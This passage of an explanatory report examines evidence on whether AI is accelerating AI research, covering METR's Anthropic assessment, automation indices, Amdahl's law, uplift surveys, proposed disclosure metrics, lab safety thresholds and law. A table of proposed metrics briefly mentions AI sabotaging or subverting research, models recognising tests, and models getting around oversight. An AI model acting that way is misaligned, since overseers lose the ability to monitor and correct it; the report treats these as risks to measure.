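The subtraction also assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing known improvements from small models one at a time. An earlier study had estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The improvements Gundlach's team tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came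 from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the previous design grows with the size of the training run.

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, the residual can rise without any new discovery. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula for capability, min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, suppose that algorithmic efficiency, *A*, stays at a million while training computation, *T*, rises from 100 to 400. Capability rises from 10,000 to 160,000, a factor of 16. The usual method divides this by the fourfold growth in computation and counts the remaining factor of four as algorithmic improvement, even though *A* did not change.

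If the laboratory then stopped buying chips, this apparent progress in algorithms would stop too, so a forecast for fixed computing power based on the historical residual could be too high. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues show conclusively that the simple subtraction is wrong for AI development so far.

Data create a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of web text and expensive material for later stages of training. A laboratory that pays thousands of experts to write training problems will show a larger residual. Unless AI systems can write those problems themselves, the gain depends on the experts and would not continue in an AI research loop that ran without them.

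### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

Even perfect data would not settle whether progress was accelerating, because the answer can depend on the unit of measurement, as it can with Good's argument. In the Elo system for rating chess players, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as many game points as the weaker player. Suppose a program starts at a rating of 2,000, gains 50 rating points a year, and keeps playing an opponent whose rating stays at 2,000. Its rating rises by the same amount each year, but the ratio of its expected score to its opponent's rises by a larger amount each year.

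| Year | Elo rating | Odds against the opponent | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises linearly and the odds rise exponentially, while the share of the points almost stops rising after year 16. All the columns describe the same games, so whether progress is accelerating depends on which column is used to measure it.

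Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the measure. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises roughly linearly with its capability score. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year in capability score therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. The same progress appears as a straight line on a chart of capability scores and as an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons.

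A system that could finish a task of any length would have an infinite time horizon, even if it still had other limits. If models ever approach that point, the doubling time of the horizon will have to shrink towards zero, even if every other measure of capability rises steadily. A shrinking doubling time could therefore result from measuring capability by task length rather than from feedback.

Sudden changes are less vulnerable to this problem. Suppose the chess program's yearly gain jumps from 50 points to 100 on a particular day. Its odds and its share of the points also start rising twice as fast on that day. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But a change of scale can remove a gradual acceleration, because any smoothly rising curve becomes a straight line on some scale.

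Feedback from AI into AI research would probably strengthen gradually, and in Burtsev's model nothing jumps when the takeoff threshold is crossed. The breaks in a progress curve that are easiest to trust are therefore more typical of a new training method or a large purchase of chips than of this feedback.

### An economist's tests for a singularity

One way around the problem of scale is to look for side effects of the suspected mechanism instead of relying on the curve. The economist William Nordhaus did this for the whole economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. He asked whether computers and software were about to cause explosive growth.

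Nordhaus reasoned that economic growth could take off only if information technology could easily replace other inputs, including workers. If it could, its falling price should already be raising the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, for example, and information technology's share of capital. Productivity and wages should also be growing faster and faster. These shares and growth rates have a definite meaning, so choosing a different unit can't change the shape of their curves.

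He ran seven tests of this kind on US data. Five gave no sign of an approaching singularity. The other two showed a trend toward one, but it was so slow that the crossing was about a century or more away.

The approach suits AI research, where one could track AI's share of the research, the cost of each gain and the time between generations. But Nordhaus's own tests would probably miss the start of a narrow acceleration in AI. His results also cover a period before AI could do much research, so they are weak evidence about the present.

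### Naam's case that no explosion is visible

In September 2026, the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that current evidence doesn't point to a sudden explosion. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

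He argues that the curves show no sign yet that progress is speeding up. According to noahpinion's summary, he also argues that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of research. He expects diminishing returns to mean that each gain in AI capability speeds up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress would require exponentially more money and computing power.

The public record supported Naam's view when he wrote, since the ECI had risen at a steady rate for about two years. He estimates that the loop is weaker than in the main calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which gave it about 60% of the strength it needed. But if labour has a weight of only a third in research, by their figures the loop is about five times too weak, which is at the lower end of Naam's range. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

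A steady progress curve is weak evidence against feedback, because AI's increasing contribution could be offsetting the growing difficulty of research, as in Burtsev's simulations. Staff and computing power have also grown quickly, so nobody knows how fast capability would have risen without AI's help.

### The reply from unreleased models

The strongest reply to Naam came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data he could not have seen, the scores of models that Anthropic had not released. The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. They had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

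*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation harder to defend. The comparison period began in March 2024, close to the break that Ho and colleagues found. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's progress roughly doubled from a rate already faster than before 2024.

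METR also addressed some rival explanations. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. On a simple reading, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for the rest of the rise to 1.9 times.

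The estimate is much less certain than the single figure suggests. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. At 1.1, there would be almost no speed-up to explain. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, which could mean that Anthropic had sped up more than its competitors, or that it had caught up with methods they already used. The data also exclude other companies' unreleased models, which could make the industry look slower than it is.

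The models in such a comparison need to be dated the same way. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. An analyst who dated older models by their public release and newer ones by the end of training would see a false acceleration. If companies typically release a model three months after training it, the switch would make a year of progress appear to take nine months, and the pace would look a third faster. METR had data on at least one older unreleased model, from 2022, but outsiders can't check the full series.

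Outside readers can check very little of the argument. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other companies a roadmap. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

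Many forecasters moved their AI predictions earlier after the report. *Quickly, There's No Time*, on thezvi, questions whether a few points on Anthropic's graph should have changed so many minds, since the companies had been describing rapid progress for months. It also warns that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in predicted dates. For example, gaining 60 ECI points would take two years at a constant rate of 30 points a year. It would take about 18 months if the rate grew by half each year, and about 15 months if the rate doubled each year.

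METR's result is evidence against Naam's claim that no acceleration is visible, at least for one company and for tasks with clear answers, but it doesn't rule out his claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing over the same period, and a single ratio between two periods can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the second period. A one-off near-doubling from better tools would produce the same ratio of 1.9 as the first year of a takeoff. Telling the two apart requires data on the rate of progress for several successive generations of models and on the inputs that went into each.

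## What laboratories measure inside their own research, and the thresholds they have set

The laboratories hold most of the data that could distinguish a one-off gain from a strengthening feedback loop. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of this data, including how much of the work AI does, how much faster staff think they work, and how much computing power goes to AI assistants. Almost all of these figures describe how much AI helps now, but the takeoff threshold depends on how much more AI would help if it were slightly better, which is harder to measure.

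### Shares of the work

The simplest figure is the share of code that AI writes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an Alphabet earnings call for the figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. This figure counts only lines in production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but that also includes scripts and experimental code.

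AI's share of code can rise without people writing less. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times the 2024 amount. On these figures, Claude mostly added code instead of replacing what people wrote. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures only the quantity of code.

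In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that covers more than code. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution without a person.

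In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

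AI therefore rated AI's own contribution. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A company could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing the AI's ratings. It would also need to use the same rating model for every edition, since a model that gives higher ratings would raise the index even if nobody worked differently.

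The share of tasks above a cutoff can jump even when automation advances steadily, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may not be an acceleration. Suppose the degree of automation varies between tasks along a bell curve, and the whole curve moves towards the "leads" cutoff by the same distance every six months. If the share above the cutoff rises from 1% to 26% in one period, it will reach about 85% in the next and more than 99% in the one after. An index of 85% in February 2027 would therefore be consistent with steady progress.

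### From a share of the work to a change in speed

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job runs only about 3.6 times as fast. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 20 hours for the unchanged part and 8 for the rest. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is the share of the original time that AI affects and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

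| Share of the original time | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 times | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | Takes no time at all | 5 times |
| 95% | 100 times | 17 times |
| 100% | 100 times | 100 times |

The share of code that AI writes is not the share of research time it affects, because researchers do much besides writing code. If coding took 30% of their time and AI wrote 80% of the code ten times faster, AI would affect only 24% of the original time, and researchers would finish the whole job about 1.3 times as fast.

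Anthropic's index also does not determine the overall speed-up. Suppose, for illustration, that its shares were shares of time, and that the 26% of work Claude leads runs ten times as fast. If the roughly 64% on which it only collaborates runs no faster, the whole runs 1.3 times as fast. If collaboration makes that work 1.5 times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 1.8 times, and if it doubles the speed, about 2.2 times. The result depends more on the collaborative work than on the 26% that made the headlines.

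Human review has already become one such limit at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they can do more of whatever has become faster. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic probably gained less than four years of research, because it had chosen not to spend that much of anyone's time on the problem. Work that people skipped when it was slow is usually worth less than the time it would have taken.

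### How much faster people work

Uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' output or speed, bears more directly on the feedback condition than AI's share of the work does. The best-known attempt to measure it is METR's early 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

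The developers in that trial thought they were working about 1.25 times as fast as before, when they were actually working at about 0.84 times their earlier speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. The models are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the overestimate is still relevant because nearly all later figures are self-reports.

Repeating the trial has become harder as AI has improved. METR changed the design in February 2026, partly because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most, the trial underestimates uplift.

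Anthropic's fourfold uplift, well above the 1.4 to 2 times in METR's May 2026 survey, is the median answer from a March poll of 130 employees across its research teams. Anthropic asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. It expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. If they overestimated by the same factor as the developers in 2025, the real uplift was about 2.7 times, though there's no particular reason to expect the same error.

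Even if a fourfold uplift were measured accurately, it would not make research four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. If labour has a weight of one third in research, doubling research effort would take an eightfold uplift.

Anthropic's question also compares a new model with no AI, whereas the feedback condition depends on what each new model adds to the one before it. If staff were 4 times as productive with this year's model as with no AI, and 3.9 times as productive with last year's, the total uplift would be large but the newer model would have added almost nothing. The METR pilot that randomly gave people either an older or a newer Claude model comes closer to measuring this added benefit. A laboratory could run the same comparison with each new model before everyone starts to use it.

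### What the computing power goes to

A company's use of computing power is harder to exaggerate than its productivity, because chips running AI assistants are unavailable for experiments. OpenAI provided evidence of this kind in July 2026, when it reported a hundredfold rise in internal coding inference (running finished models to write code) as a share of research computing power.

The share of OpenAI's research chip use that goes to AI coding grew 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%. Only the second rise would make AI coding one of the main uses of the company's research chips.

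Cunningham and colleagues show how a laboratory could estimate the strength of the feedback from its spending. If the laboratory divides its budget optimally, the last dollar spent on each input brings the same gain, because otherwise it would move money to the input that brings more. Each input's share of research spending then equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. For example, if inference takes 10% of the budget, 1% more inference raises research effort by about 0.1%.

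A better model also makes each unit of inference more useful. Older studies imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as 16% to 35% more inference. In their notation, this is a factor of e^γ, with γ between 0.15 and 0.3. The rise in research effort per ECI point is then roughly

γ × inference's share of research spending.

If inference takes 10% of the research budget, each ECI point adds about 1.5% to 3%, far below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration in the main calibration. Inference would have to take between half and all of the budget to reach 15%.

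This calculation suggests that a rise in inference's share of research spending towards one half would be a warning sign, but its assumptions are uncertain. The value of γ comes from combining two studies that used different tasks and earlier models. Companies may also take time to adjust their budgets to a new model, and a hundredfold shift in six months suggests that OpenAI's budget was still adjusting. If so, inference's current share understates how much AI contributes.

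The published figure also differs from the one used in the formula. OpenAI reported coding inference as a share of research computing power, whereas the formula uses all research inference as a share of the whole budget, including salaries. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the latter share, though laboratories could calculate it from their own accounts.

### How long AI works without help

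Autonomy most directly affects whether the supply of AI researchers can grow without more people. If every agent needs constant attention, running more agents requires more staff. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

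OpenAI's agents still need considerable human help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-line clarification or an hour of repairs, so counting interventions doesn't measure how much human time each task took.

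Anthropic counts success differently, so the two companies' results aren't comparable. It counts a coding session as successful only if another Claude model judges that Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. Many of OpenAI's successes might count as failures under this rule. Anthropic reports that its success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

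A more useful measure would be the hours of AI work completed for each hour of human attention. Suppose half of all six-hour tasks need a ten-minute intervention. The average is five minutes of attention per task, so one person could keep about 72 agents working. If only one task in 20 needed help, the same person could manage 720. The supply of AI labour would grow tenfold with no extra staff, provided the company had enough chips and people didn't need to check the finished work.

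Checking already depends mostly on AI. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor screened every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Staff also supervise agents by directing them in their daily work, but most of the formal monitoring can grow without more people.

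### The measurements that outsiders want

Well before Anthropic published its index, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. Several concern oversight, because companies may automate research faster than they learn to supervise it.

| Metric | Mainly about | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | Automation and progress | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
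| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Automation and progress | Results depend on the people and tasks |
| How often company checks catch an AI told to sabotage research | Oversight | An AI acting on orders may behave differently from one acting unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or sabotage | Oversight | Models may recognise that they are in a test |
| Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given performance | Progress | Many causes can produce the same fall |
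| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Automation and progress | Self-reports are unreliable |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Automation and oversight | Staff may understate it |
| How researchers spend their time | Automation and oversight | Software can't track thinking |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Oversight | Companies may define defects differently |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Oversight | Some attempts escape detection |
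| Number and performance of researchers | Automation, progress and oversight | Hiring changes for many reasons |
| How the company divides its computing power | Automation | Customer demand also affects it |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Automation | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Automation and oversight | Practice may differ from the written rules |

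They intend these to be used together. For example, internal inference could grow because the whole company is growing, but if it grows much faster than the inference sold to customers, automation is a better explanation. A fall in the number of researchers would be a poor early sign, because AI can make each researcher more valuable until it can replace them. Hiring could therefore rise until shortly before full automation.

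The list also separates research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable. This matters because a loop that sped up both equally would pose a different risk from one that sped up only capabilities. According to Anthropic figures reported by Mint, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development in one week in July, and about 12% of the part that AI-driven work used. By that measure, AI-driven work devoted a larger share to safety than the rest did, but computing power is a weak guide to effort in a field that relies heavily on people.

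Most of the metrics record automation after it has happened, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could miss the most important change. Suppose AI makes 95% of the work a hundred times faster, while people still do the last 5% at the old pace. Research then runs about 17 times as fast as before. If AI takes over the last 5% and speeds it up equally, measured automation rises by only five points, but research goes from 17 to 100 times its original speed.

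Cunningham and colleagues want a narrower set of disclosures, chosen to fill the gaps in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

| What companies could disclose | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train models since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth in human research effort |
| Spending on experiments and on inference over time | How much each input contributes |
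| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in research effort as a whole |
| Trials of how much a more capable model adds | The effect of capability on research effort |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to progress |
| Efficiency gains at several scales of training | The effect of efficiency on capability |

The first four would greatly improve estimates of the return to research, which currently rest on growth rates from different periods and sources. The trials would address the hardest unknown. Interviews with staff could show, for example, whether AI struggles more with choosing ideas or carrying them out.

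The two groups differ on how public the data should be. Cunningham and colleagues think their list could feasibly be shared publicly. Chan and colleagues rate data on how a company divides its computing power as highly sensitive, and note that many leading companies stopped disclosing the computation used in pre-training in 2024. They suggest confidential reports to governments, with the data perhaps published as industry-wide totals. Such totals could hide one laboratory pulling away from the rest, but Burtsev's analysis suggests that they could also reveal feedback between companies that no single laboratory would see.

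Companies would collect most of this data themselves and might have reasons to distort it. A company worried about regulation might understate automation, while one seeking investment might overstate it. Independent auditors could run surveys and check accounts, though they could verify spending more easily than judgements about who had an idea.

### Why better data may leave both camps unmoved

The July 2025 workshop on automated AI research found a deeper problem, which is that much of the same evidence can fit any of the several scenarios for automation that Toner and colleagues describe.

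In one scenario, AI takes over more and more tasks, and the overall speed-up grows from 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold. In a second, AI automates tasks in the same way, but each improvement needs so much more research than the last that capabilities level off. In a third, based on Amdahl's law, AI handles coding and experiments, but the work that people still do limits the overall speed-up. In a fourth, which the workshop report calls the expanding pie, automation keeps uncovering new kinds of work that only people can do.

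If Anthropic's index rose from 26% to 60%, someone who expects an explosion could conclude that the last human tasks were disappearing. Someone who favours Amdahl's law could answer that the automated tasks were always the ones that are easy to describe and check, so the rise only means that research is closer to being limited by the tasks that remain. Someone who believes in the expanding pie could point out that the index uses a list of tasks from July 2026, so it can't include human work that appeared later.

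People also disagree about what poor results mean. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took it as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software tools around the models and predicted that the models would catch up quickly once those tools improved.

Both camps can protect their forecasts by interpreting results after seeing them. Committing to predictions in advance would make this harder. For example, the camps could agree on a fixed list of research tasks, and each could predict how fast algorithmic efficiency will grow once AI leads 60% of them. If AI led 60% and efficiency grew no faster, the explosion camp's forecast would have failed. The laboratory could also record each new kind of human work as it appeared, which would test the claim that the pie of human work is expanding.

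Toner and colleagues suggest tracking AI's progress up a ladder of research skills, from engineering to running experiments, then proposing ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or for strategy and leadership. Because useful evidence about the top of the ladder might arrive only shortly before full automation, they propose watching how long AI takes to reach each lower step. That is a reasonable stopgap, although the time from engineering to experiments may be a poor guide to the time from experiments to strategy.

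The participants agreed that the data would be very valuable despite these difficulties. Even data that cannot settle the long-run dispute can show how fast research is moving now.

### Levels that call for stronger safeguards

The leading companies' safety policies name levels of AI research ability and the precautions each level requires. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's level as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In practice this means that AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. A model reaches OpenAI's High level when it helps each researcher, relative to 2024, as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

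The table adds the higher levels in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 policies.

| Policy | Level | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | AI doubles the pace of progress | Speed |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, High | Every researcher has the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Help for each researcher |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, Critical | AI fully automates AI research, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Automation or speed |
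| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, acceleration | AI use has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Automation |

None of these indicates whether the feedback can sustain itself. A model could reach OpenAI's High level without research speeding up much if computing power for experiments were the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's automation level resembles R&D automatability, which doesn't imply self-sustaining acceleration.

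Anthropic's level is the easiest to test because it includes a number, but a laboratory could reach it even if its loop was never strong enough to sustain itself. For example, a laboratory might be just below the takeoff threshold, where each doubling of efficiency slows the growth rate by about 7%, as in the earlier example with λ below β. Efficiency has been tripling each year when a new generation of tools raises the pace to 2.5 times what it was, and no further outside help arrives. Progress would then stay above twice the old pace for about 11 months.

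The loop can be above the takeoff threshold for years before the trigger fires. In the earlier example with λ above β, the growth rate took about four and a half years to double. In Burtsev's "weak supercriticality" scenario, where the pace hardly rises while the loop is above the threshold, the trigger might never fire.

The result also depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline. Compared with the years before the ECI's 2024 acceleration, the industry came close to doubling its pace before AI was clearly helping researchers much. Requiring that AI be the cause prevents such a false alarm, but it also makes the result depend on a causal judgement that outsiders will find difficult to check.

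Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that it had not reached its threshold. METR's later estimate, based on Anthropic's unreleased models, is broadly consistent with this. METR estimated that the pace was about 1.9 times the earlier one and would have been about 1.2 times without AI, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. At the top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8 times, the same calculation gives slightly more than 2, so the estimate is too uncertain to show clearly whether Anthropic had reached its threshold.

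Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which had reached a similar conclusion, and found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey in the report gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Sampling error alone can be large. If none of 20 randomly chosen researchers thinks that a model could replace a colleague, as many as 14% of all researchers could still think so, at the 95% confidence level.

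METR also objected that the argument didn't account for how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR kept both objections after updating its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. The reviews covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they don't apply to Mythos Preview or later models.

A trigger based on speed still has a good case behind it, because much of the danger comes from having less time to test models, fix faults and prepare the public. That danger is the same whether or not the acceleration could sustain itself. If the pace of progress doubles, a safety team that needs a year to study a new generation of models will face two generations in that year, and knowing that the pace will fall again later won't help the team much.

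A speed trigger is also more practical than one based on feedback strength. A company can estimate its rate of progress from its own models, though this is hard to do reliably. Estimating feedback strength requires several elasticities that nobody has measured well, and a company could dispute any of them to avoid acting.

It would be sensible to add a second trigger for cases the first one misses. A laboratory could measure how much each new model raises research effort per ECI point and act when the figure approaches the level that the laboratory's own growth rates require. It could also act if the pace rose over three successive generations after adjusting for staff and computing power, even if the total increase were well below twofold. Either rule would produce some false alarms, so the first response could be an outside review instead of a halt.

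### What the law requires companies to reveal

Few laws require AI developers to report the most useful figures, on how much of their research AI does and whether that research is speeding up. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each large frontier developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. Chan and colleagues note that this includes the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. But a company can describe its procedure in full without disclosing those figures.

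In Europe, the AI Act requires some disclosure of the computation used to train the models it covers, and a Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Cunningham and colleagues want training computation reported, among other figures, but the law doesn't make companies publish it in a form that outsiders could use to track progress. Toner and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither the Code nor SB 53 did much to reveal the signs of automated research. They also point out that the AI Act might not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, and a takeoff could begin with such models.

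Stricter rules could have drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already shared useful information informally. A legal duty might lead companies to send every answer through their lawyers, and a fixed list of figures could become outdated as research changes. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give governments detailed information in private and publish a more general account. Protection for whistleblowers, which SB 53 includes, would help reveal what companies leave out of both accounts. Most older protections cover only illegal conduct, and a laboratory can legally let its research accelerate without telling anyone.
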